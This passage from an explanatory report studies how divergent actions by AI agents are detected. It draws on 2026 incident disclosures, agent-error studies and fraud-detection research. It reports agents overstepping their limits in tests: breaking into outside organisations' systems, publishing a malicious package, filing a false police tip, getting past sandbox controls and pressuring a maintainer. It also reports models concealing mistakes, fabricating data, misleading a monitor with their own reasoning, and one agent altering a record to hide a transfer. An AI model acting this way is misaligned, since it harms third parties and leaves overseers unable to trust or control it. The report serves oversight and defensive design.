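| EffectMatch, three database tasks | 9 | 28% |
| EffectMatch, twelve business tasks | 39 | 7.4% |
| EffectMatch, 206 business tasks | 164 | 1.8% |
| TraceGrant, execution faults | 63 | 4.6% |
| TraceGrant, incomplete tasks | 24 | 12% |

The 164 cases are the 118 omissions and 46 repeated writes that changed the result. Even these bounds may be too low, because faults in the same task aren't fully independent. For example, if the approved outcome for a task left out a table, EffectMatch could miss several faults in that task at once. Treating the twelve business tasks as the independent cases raises the bound from 7.4% to 22%.

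The same reasoning applies to the agents that never carried out a rejected action. Deng and colleagues used a slightly different formula on 100 cases and put the upper limit at 3.7% for each model.

The formula also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the faults that matter. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a trial with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Running more cases doesn't make up for testing too few kinds of fault. TraceGrant stopped every attack in 949 standard AgentDojo cases, which would give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the attack success rate if the cases were independent. Attacks written against TraceGrant then succeeded in 2% of cases.

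### Faults that nobody planted

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied mistakes that agents had made on their own in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications that agents operate by writing code. If the code fails partway through, its earlier actions have already taken effect. The agent sees an error, rewrites the code and often repeats those actions.

The researchers replayed 200 of these episodes and took snapshots of the database before and after the failed code ran, and at the end of the run. Two language models independently labelled any harm, and a researcher reviewed every episode labelled harmful. In 143 episodes, the outcome was clear and the snapshots confirmed that the failed code had changed the database. The agent's recovery left harm behind in 30 of them. After adjusting for how they sampled the episodes, the researchers estimated that this happens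 in 24.6% of such episodes, with a 95% range of 15.6% to 34.4%. Most of the harm was duplication, but some agents emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled or ordered the wrong product.

Trofimov and Novikov then tested a simple rule that raises an alert when an agent repeats a type of call that has already succeeded. Its alerts were right 91% of the time. It found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harmful recoveries, because an agent can delete a cart or order the wrong product without repeating a call. A second rule, which looked for extra copies in the snapshots, found 64% of the duplications and 35% of all harmful recoveries.

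Neither rule compares the result with an itemised approval. A full comparison should also catch deletions and wrong orders, but the study didn't test one, so the 41% is not an estimate of how well EffectMatch would do on natural faults. Nobody has published that figure for any of the systems in this section.

The study also shows that a comparison can miss changes without any warning. The snapshot software skipped large tables, so it initially missed every change to a shopping cart. The researchers discovered this by testing the software on changes they knew had happened. They had also initially labelled seven episodes harmless because the snapshots showed no difference, but the agent had written to tables that the snapshots did not cover.

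## How AI companies discovered unpermitted actions in 2026

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents in their tests had acted on real systems without permission. Nobody had planted these faults, so the disclosures give some idea of how people discover divergences in practice and how long it takes them.

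### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it tests how well the model can attack computer systems. In one type of exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts stated that the models had no internet access but set no limits on where they could search. But the machines had a live internet connection after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

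In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 entered one company's systems in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model compromised a third organisation's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

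The earliest of these runs took place in April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July. The review covered 141,006 runs and identified all three incidents by the next day. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's security systems had removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of it only from its own review.

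In September, Anthropic reported that the July scan had missed some transcripts. A transcript is the stored record of a run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Staff found the missing transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, unnoticed for about seven months, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered a third party's systems in January.

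Like the database snapshots that skipped AppWorld's large tables, the July scan gave no warning that records were missing. The January transcript also showed that the model had tried to abandon its task eight times. A fault in the harness settings kept the run going. Software could detect this without checking network records, by flagging any run that continues after the agent has tried to end it.

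Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those in a second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity. This is fairly good evidence about what the transcripts contain, but the first stage would have missed a connection that left no trace in them.

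Transcripts also include the model's account of its own situation, which can mislead a reviewer. In July, Anthropic reported that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic also found that a monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

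### The false police tip and other cases from October

Anthropic's conclusion about the wider scan left room for milder cases, and the company described several a month later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
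- working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in a tool that fetches web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders have little information for checking that assessment.

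The best-documented case is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled out a form on a police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model was told not to submit anything destructive, and describes the tip as a made-up eyewitness account.

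Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model filed it, and told the police on 7 October. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the police department said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must do everything necessary to keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

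The spam filter kept the tip from wasting a detective's time, but it also removed the best chance that someone outside Anthropic would question the tip. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which should prevent similar submissions but doesn't help find past ones.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

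OpenAI's incident began in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI (2026), the models ran in an isolated environment where they could install software packages through an internal service but had no direct internet access. From 8 July, agents got past these controls. Between 11 and 13 July, while looking for answers to the test, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

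Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system that the company had detected earlier that week. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

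On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and its records contained the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies compared their records and established the connection 12 days after the agents first reached the internet.

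OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the package service to exchange messages with other agents, and noticed some disallowed internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the package service. They took that installation offline and added restrictions. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

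OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The people who handled the tools' exceptions either let the work continue or restarted it before they understood the cause. The leaders of incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or why it mattered.

OpenAI published six more reports on 16 September. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* lists attempts to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission, all during training or evaluation. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company is introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. That could help with failures like the one in June, when information did not reach the people who could act on it.

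### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools for a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents had no specific instructions against using that access in other ways or manipulating people. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

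Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the Mythos 5 figure at nine of 43 runs, about one in five. Errors in some prompts led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the challenge could be solved within them.

The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that people commonly use to hide the source of their traffic. The test team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

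The shortest delay among these cases was three days, and that depended partly on luck. AISI says general monitoring raised the alert, not a system built to watch the test. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, the traffic might not have looked unusual enough to flag.

### Whether matching would have found them sooner

The following comparison is inferred from the published accounts, not tested. Suppose each organisation had written down the limits on its agent and compared them every night with network connections or submitted forms, recorded where the agent could not alter the record.

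| Case | Delay before the organisation knew | Limit at the time | Would a nightly match have exposed it sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January incident | About 7 months | No internet access | Yes |
| Anthropic, three later incidents | Up to about 3 months | No internet access | Yes |
| False police tip | 72 days | Submit nothing destructive | Only with a stricter limit, such as "submit no forms" |
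| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 12 days | Package installation only | Probably, if the record covered the package service's outside connections |
| AISI | 3 days | Internet access with no limits on its use | No |

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are the clearest case, because any connection to the internet would have contradicted the stated limit. Anthropic says that live monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and Irregular could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly. Irregular built the tests in which all four incidents occurred, so comparing the traffic with the stated limit in January might also have prevented the later three. That limit would have had to come from the test's design, because the machines' settings allowed the connection and the traffic would have matched them.

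The vague limit makes the police tip hard for a program to check. A program can count submitted forms, but someone has to read a submission to decide whether it is destructive. In another of the October cases, an agent reached restricted data on a site it had permission to visit. A network record would probably not expose this, because the connection would look the same whether or not the agent reached that data.

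OpenAI would have needed a record of the package service's outbound connections. The agents' own machines were allowed to contact the package service, so their connections to it would have been within the limit. The package service also had legitimate reasons to contact outside sites, so a reviewer would have had to compare each destination with a list of approved package sources. This check could have flagged the connections on 8 July, 11 days before the alert. But the team would still have had to act on the flag, and it had already let a suspicious run continue.

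In the AISI case, an alert for unusual behaviour caught what the agent did. A program that compared the agent's actions with its permission would have missed it, because AISI's permission contained nothing to check the actions against. Even with a limit such as "download tools only", the program would have needed a detailed record of the agent's actions. GitHub hosts both useful tools and the project that the agent targeted, so a list of visited sites would not distinguish a download from a malicious contribution.

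Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to specify the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The prompt should phrase the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment. A live monitor should receive the same limits and end any run that breaks them. Before the incidents, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests.

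### Why these cases give no detection rate

The disclosures don't provide enough information to calculate a detection rate, because they include only the divergences that somebody found and chose to publish, and the rate requires the total number. The July scan identified six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but this figure doesn't measure what fraction of all incidents were discovered.

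The July scan found three of the four incidents now known, so it found at most 75% of the serious incidents of this kind that had occurred by then. Any incident still undiscovered would lower the percentage.

The September scan found all four incidents again, but four successes are weak evidence. By the formula in the previous section, they are compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%, assuming they are a random sample. They are probably easier cases, since someone had already found them. Anthropic also found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built the monitors after the incidents, so this is little evidence that they would catch other kinds of behaviour.

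The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A company that searches less therefore has less to report. The article also notes that researchers said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed.

The delays are biased too, as in studies of fraud, because a delay can't be measured until someone finds the case. At the end of July, the longest known delay at Anthropic was about three months. The January incident was already older than that, but no one had found it yet.

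## What occupational fraud studies say about detection

Companies have disclosed only a handful of agent incidents, but investigators have collected data for thirty years on *occupational fraud*, in which employees enrich themselves by deliberately misusing their employer's resources or assets. The culprit often has legitimate access to the money or the records, just as an agent may hold a valid permission. Employers discover some of these frauds through reconciliation, and the data give some idea of how it compares with other detection methods.

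### A survey of solved cases

The largest collection of cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, including 876 from the United States and Canada. In an online survey, ACFE asked examiners to describe the largest case each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable.

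These rules exclude frauds that nobody noticed and frauds that an examiner noticed but couldn't attribute to anyone. Asking for the largest case probably leaves out many small frauds, including some that a routine check stopped after the first bad payment. Among the included cases, the median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration | Median loss |
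|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months | $138,000 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months | $138,000 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months | $93,000 |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months | $133,000 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months | $163,000 |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% | 7 months | $138,000 |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months | $334,000 |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months | $500,000 |

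The losses come from ACFE's statistical table of detection methods, which covers only 1,044 cases. A chart elsewhere in the same report gives different medians, up to $890,000. Small differences in the last column mean little because losses can vary widely within one detection method. For example, the middle half of the table's 77 frauds detected through reconciliation cost between $25,000 and $575,000.

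Frauds detected by reconciliation had lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 12 months for those detected by tips. ACFE concludes that active methods, such as reconciliation and surveillance, can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones, such as notification by police. Some of that gap may reflect the kinds of fraud each method detects. Cash missing from a till creates a discrepancy in the accounts that reconciliation can expose within weeks, whereas a kickback from a supplier may create no discrepancy.

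Tips uncover far more frauds than any other method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found something similar in the reported frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. Detection depended more on employees, journalists and industry regulators than on investors, auditors and the securities regulator. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could expect a financial reward.

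### Why 5% is not a detection rate

The 5% figure for reconciliation is a share of detected frauds, so it doesn't measure what share of all frauds reconciliation catches.

Suppose employees commit 1,000 frauds and their employers eventually discover all of them. Reconciliation covers the accounts involved in 100 of these frauds and is the first method to detect 50 of those 100. It therefore accounts for only 5% of all detections (50 ÷ 1,000), but it detected 50% of the frauds where employers applied it (50 ÷ 100).

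The general relation is

rate where applied = share × *d* ÷ *c*

Here *d* is the fraction of all frauds that anyone detects, and *c* is the fraction of all frauds that reconciliation covers. In the example, *d* is 1 and *c* is 0.1, so the rate is 5% × 1 ÷ 0.1 = 50%.

ACFE's data include neither number. ACFE asked which of 18 anti-fraud controls each victim had, but account reconciliation was not on the list. Data monitoring was on the list, and 49% of victims had it. If that control is the same as the "automated transaction or data monitoring" in the table, it was first to expose about 6% (3 ÷ 49) of the detected frauds at organisations that used it. The same calculation for external audits, which 83% of victims had, gives about 2.4%. Both figures exclude undetected frauds.

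The survey also records only the method that first detected each fraud. If a colleague reports a false invoice on Monday and the month-end reconciliation would have exposed it on Friday, the case counts as a tip. Reconciliation may therefore be able to find more frauds than its share suggests, even among the cases ACFE collected. If a match stops a false payment before any money leaves, there may be no loss for an examiner to investigate.

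### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

Estimating *d* requires some way of counting undetected frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, including Enron. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion. They had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) had similar reasons to look.

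The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the companies could not have anticipated the extra scrutiny. The calculation rests on two assumptions:

- Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies.
- The extra scrutiny exposed all of the fraud at Andersen's former clients.

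If both assumptions hold, the normal detection rate is the share of other companies caught divided by the share of former Andersen clients caught. In a hypothetical case where 3% of other companies and 9% of former Andersen clients are caught, the normal rate is 3 ÷ 9, or one in three.

The best estimate from the real data was almost the same, at 33%, with a 95% range of 24% to 45%. It covers frauds that auditors exposed and restatements (corrections to published accounts), excluding clerical errors. The rate was higher on two other measures, at 47% for all kinds of securities fraud and 52% for accounting cases that the US securities regulator pursued.

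The first assumption is fairly well supported. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients were no more prone to misconduct than other companies. A repeat of the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention should have faded, found no clear difference between the groups. If Andersen's clients had simply been more prone to misconduct, the gap should have persisted.

The second assumption is almost certainly false, so the one-third estimate is an upper bound, apart from sampling error. In the invented example, if a tenth of the fraud at former Andersen clients stayed hidden, the true figure there would be 10%, not 9%, and the normal detection rate would fall from 33% to 30%.

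The one-third figure also concerns a different offence. Dyck and colleagues studied alleged misconduct by large companies, mostly misleading statements to investors, and the companies settled the securities cases out of court. Most of ACFE's cases involve employees stealing from their employer, and only 6% involve financial statement fraud. One-third is a poor guide to how many employee thefts go unnoticed, but it shows how far below 1 *d* can be. The next table applies it to reconciliation's 5% share as an illustration.

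| Fraction of all frauds that reconciliation covers | Rate if every fraud is found | Rate if one in three is found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 25% | 20% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 10% | 3.3% |

A share of 5% is consistent with every rate in the table. Reconciliation could be a strong check that few employers apply widely or a weak one that many do, and someone deciding whether to reconcile an agent's work can't tell which from that share.

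### Controls and smaller losses

ACFE also compared the median loss and duration at organisations with and without each of the 18 controls.

| Control | Loss with it | Loss without it | Difference | Duration with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% | 10 and 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% | 9 and 16 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% | 8 and 16 months |
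| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% | 12 and 18 months |
| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 36% | 12 and 12 months |

Having a code of conduct is associated with the same 50% reduction as surprise audits, even though a code can't find a false invoice. A code might discourage some theft, but it is more likely that organisations with one differ in other ways. They probably have more of the other controls, and perhaps more careful managers. The results for data monitoring and surprise audits are therefore less impressive than they first appear.

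Organisation size alone is unlikely to explain the 50% gap in losses between organisations with and without data monitoring. Among organisations with fewer than 100 employees, 17% had data monitoring, compared with 58% of larger ones, but median losses varied only from $100,000 to $126,000 across ACFE's four size groups. The fraudster's rank may matter more. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees, and they are well placed to block or override a control.

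Because the data contain only detected frauds, a control can also lower the median loss without saving any money. Suppose three companies with data monitoring lose $10,000, $50,000 and $150,000 to one fraud each, and three companies without it lose the same amounts. Monitoring detects all three frauds in the first group, but only after the money is gone. In the second group, anyone notices only the $150,000 fraud. The median detected loss is $50,000 with monitoring and $150,000 without it, a reduction of 67%, although both groups lost $210,000.

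ACFE carefully describes the controls as "associated with" lower losses and quicker detection. The data don't support the headings that label some of them the "most effective."

### Two studies that changed the control

Better evidence of cause comes from studies in which only some places received an anti-fraud control, for reasons unrelated to how much people were stealing.

For *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that auditors would definitely come.

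Olken's team measured the theft by comparing the report with independent evidence of the result, as a reconciliation of an agent's work must also do. Engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The team then compared its estimate of the true cost with the village's reported spending, item by item. It also built test roads to find out how much material normally disappears during honest construction, so that it would not count ordinary waste as theft. Basing a tolerance on measured losses in this way is sounder than choosing a convenient round percentage.

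On average, about 24% of reported spending was missing. The promise of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, but almost 20% was still unaccounted for in the audited villages. One reason may be that the auditors mostly found procedural problems and seldom found proof that could support a prosecution. The audits also led project officials to give more jobs to family members, which suggests that some replaced one form of corruption with another.

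Each village had to account for every rupiah it received, so its books could look complete even when money was missing, and the discrepancy appeared only when somebody measured the road.

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied software that flags theft by restaurant staff. A server might, for example, take a customer's cash and then cancel the sale on the till. The software looked for such patterns in sales records and sent managers a weekly report. Five chains installed it at 392 US restaurants on different dates, which depended mainly on the schedule of the vendor's installation team, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had the reports with those still waiting.

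Identifiable theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant, mostly because existing staff changed their behavior rather than because managers replaced them. The software flagged only thefts too blatant for a server to explain away, so the total drop in theft could be larger. Weekly revenue rose by about $2,975, possibly because servers worked harder for tips or because the reports also stopped theft the software couldn't identify.

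The 22% is a change in weekly theft at the same restaurants, whereas the 53% that ACFE associates with data monitoring is a difference in median loss between organisations that had already discovered a fraud. The restaurant study is much better evidence of what monitoring causes, at least for small thefts that leave a trace in sales records.

### Falsified records

The culprits tried to hide what they had done in all but 11% of the cases in ACFE's survey. They created fraudulent physical documents in 39% of cases and altered genuine ones in 33%. They created false electronic files in 28% and altered existing ones in 28%. Some cases are counted in more than one of these categories.

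Matching works only if a would-be forger can't write or replace the receipt. If someone had forged a receipt for all 100 chairs in the earlier example, the three documents would have agreed and the supplier would have collected the full $8,000.

In 7% of cases, the culprit forced or altered an account reconciliation, for instance by entering a false adjustment to make two balances agree. Reconciliation was the first thing to expose the fraud in slightly fewer cases, 5%. The two groups may overlap, since a clumsy adjustment can reveal the fraud, but the comparison is a good reason to keep the person or agent under review away from the reconciliation.

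### What carries over to agents

Fraud investigators look for people with a motive. In 84% of ACFE's cases, the perpetrator showed at least one behavioural warning sign, most often living beyond their means. Agents show no such signs, and many of their divergences need no motive. For example, the CrewAI software dropped approved actions because of a scheduling fault, which the threat of an audit would not have corrected.

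This affects how to read the two studies of cause, because both controls worked at least partly by deterrence. Villages knew that auditors were coming, and restaurant servers changed their behaviour once managers received reports. A team that adds reconciliation to an agent's work should not expect the agent itself to improve by 8 points or 22%. The benefit has to come from finding divergences and then holding, reversing or repairing them. Agents and employees differ less in concealment. OpenAI's September disclosures included attempts by models to hide mistakes and fabricate data, so it is unwise to treat an agent's records as more trustworthy than an employee's just because the agent has nothing to gain.

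Agents also work faster than people. The median time before reconciliation exposed a fraud was eight months, long enough for someone to submit eight false monthly invoices. In the same period, an agent that issues 100 refunds a day and gets one in a hundred wrong would make about 240 errors. Monthly reconciliation is tolerable for a bank account but too slow for that agent. A repeated error gives a check more chances to find it, unless the check misses it for the same reason every time.

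An operator can keep more reliable and complete records of an agent's work than an employer typically has of an employee's. Much of the evidence in a fraud case is paper that somebody can forge, and an employer may reconcile only some of its accounts. An agent's work passes through software, so its operator can arrange for an independent recorder to capture every change inside the observation boundary and compare each one with an approval. This can bring *c* in the formula above close to 1 for those changes. The operator can at least list the systems that remain outside the boundary. Reconciliation could then account for far more than 5% of detections, though the fraud data aren't enough to estimate the share.

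Tips are harder to replace. An employee who pads invoices has colleagues who may notice and report it, but an agent working overnight may have none. Outsiders are the nearest substitute, and they supplied about a third of the tips in ACFE's cases. In 2026, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, but the two organisations that Anthropic first reached about its July findings had noticed nothing. Even a customer who spots a wrong refund may not know that an agent issued it, or whom to tell. An operator can make reports from outsiders more likely by putting a contact address and a task reference on every message and payment the agent sends.

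## When one agent approves, acts and checks

Someone who both orders 100 chairs and signs for them can easily forge the receipt. Segregation of duties prevents this by giving approval, execution, record-keeping and checking to different parties. The manager who approves an order doesn't receive the goods, the clerk who counts them doesn't pay the supplier, and a third person compares the documents. Producing a false set of matching records then takes at least two people, who must trust each other to keep quiet. Separating the duties also catches honest mistakes, because the clerk and the manager are unlikely to make the same one.

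An AI agent can do all four jobs, and public descriptions of agent systems seldom make clear whether anyone else does the checking. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources. Of these, 37 clearly described how the system records the agent's actions, but only four clearly described an independent validator. Shi and DiFranzo chose detailed sources, and a system may have controls that its documents leave out, so the study doesn't show how many agents check their own work.

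### What each merger of roles allows

Suppose the owner of a business wants invoice 4711 paid, but an agent pays invoice 4712 instead. A single agent that holds any two of the three roles (approving, acting and checking) can make that payment look right, by mistake or on purpose. How it can do so depends on which two roles it holds.

| Roles one agent holds | How the wrong payment passes | What could still expose it |
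|---|---|---|
| Approving and acting | The agent approves 4712 and pays it | The owner's original request |
| Acting and recording | The agent pays 4712 and records 4711 | The bank's record of the payment |
| Acting and checking | The agent compares its own payment with the approval and overlooks the error | A fresh comparison of the same records |
| Approving and recording | Another agent pays 4712, and this one changes the approval or the record to fit | The bank's record and a saved copy of the approval |
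| Approving and checking | The agent finds the mismatch and issues a late approval for 4712 | The date on the approval |
| Recording and checking | The agent finds the mismatch and changes the record to 4711 | The bank's record |

The easiest case to repair is the one where the same agent acts and checks, because the permission and the evidence are still accurate and someone else can compare them again. If an agent writes both the permission and the evidence, the two documents will agree whether or not the payment was right, so even a more careful checker will only confirm that they agree.

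*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation that came close to this. GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing a startup. At the founder's request, it told 11 investors that the company had $180,000 to distribute, although the lawyer had written that no notice should go out before she approved the figure. The company's asset file listed about $217,000 in two bank accounts and a $35,000 transfer to the founder. When the founder later asked the agent to remove the line about the transfer, it substituted a vague "reserve" line. The file then totalled $180,000, so anyone who compared it with the notices would have found an exact match.

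The founder then asked for new board minutes implying that the board had approved the $35,000, and the agent refused. If it had agreed, the same agent would have sent the notices, altered the evidence and forged the permission. The lawyer planned to recalculate the figure from bank statements, which is the right check because the bank writes them. The researchers were looking for failures, and the founder, not the agent, was committing fraud, so the case shows what can happen when one agent holds all these roles but not how often it does.

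### What collusion figures show

When duties are separate, a dishonest employee may need an accomplice. ACFE recorded how many people took part in each fraud in its survey:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

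ACFE suggests that the larger losses are "likely due in part" to groups being better able to bypass controls. That is plausible, since a buyer and a receiving clerk can together produce a matching order and receipt. But the survey didn't test it, and the number of thieves could explain some of the difference. Two people who steal $125,000 take $62,500 each, not much more than the $55,000 a lone thief takes. In groups of three or more, each person takes at most $108,000, so headcount alone doesn't explain those losses.

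The type of fraud matters too. More than half of the corruption cases involved several people, as one would expect of bribes and kickbacks. Corruption also had a higher median loss than theft of assets ($150,000 compared with $100,000).

The median fraud lasted 12 months for all three group sizes, so groups caused larger losses by stealing faster rather than by hiding from controls for longer. A group might still bypass a control that limits the size of each payment, and the data exclude groups that were never caught. Many of the thieves also didn't need an accomplice to get past a control. Examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33% of cases and an override of existing controls in another 19%.

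### How separate agents fail together

Separating duties between two AI agents can fail even without the agreement that collusion between people requires, because whatever caused one agent's mistake may also affect the other.

Most obviously, the agent that pays and the agent that checks can share a model. If a manager asks for payment of "the March invoice" and the supplier has one dated in March and another due in March, two copies of the same model will probably pick the same one. If that is the wrong one, the checker passes the payer's mistake. Two different models can also make the same mistake if the company gives both a prompt with the wrong refund rule. The agents can also share context. For example, a checker may read the payer's note that "4712 replaces 4711" and take it as fact. Anthropic found that a monitor would probably have missed one of its 2026 incidents for this reason.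 Finally, both agents may look up a supplier's bank account in the same table after somebody has altered it.

Engineers call this *common-cause failure*, and it can remove most of the benefit of a second check. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of divergences, and a divergence gets through only if both miss it. If the checks are independent, they both miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If a share *s* of each check's misses comes from a common cause, then

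missed by both = *s* × *p* + ((1 − *s*) × *p*)²

Here *p* is the miss rate of each check. The first term covers misses from the shared cause, which always happen together, and the second covers misses that coincide by chance. With *p* at 10% and *s* at 30%, the result is 3% + 0.49%, or about 3.5%.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by both | Out of 1,000 divergences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10 |
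| 30% | 3.5% | 35 |
| All | 10% | 100 |

Adding a third check of the same kind hardly helps. If it also misses 10% and has the same shared cause, all three will miss 3% + 0.03% = 3.03%. Keeping two checks but reducing the common share from 30% to 10% lowers the figure to 1.8%. So a team with two similar checkers should usually make them less alike before adding another.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

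Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have agreed a third of the time. In a second dataset of 349 models, the agreement was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

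Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some models also served as judges, grading other models' answers. They overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

The 60% describes only questions that both models got wrong, so it can't replace the 30% in the arithmetic above. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives more useful figures. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known labels, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

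For two checks with the same miss rate *p* and an error correlation *r*, the share that both miss is

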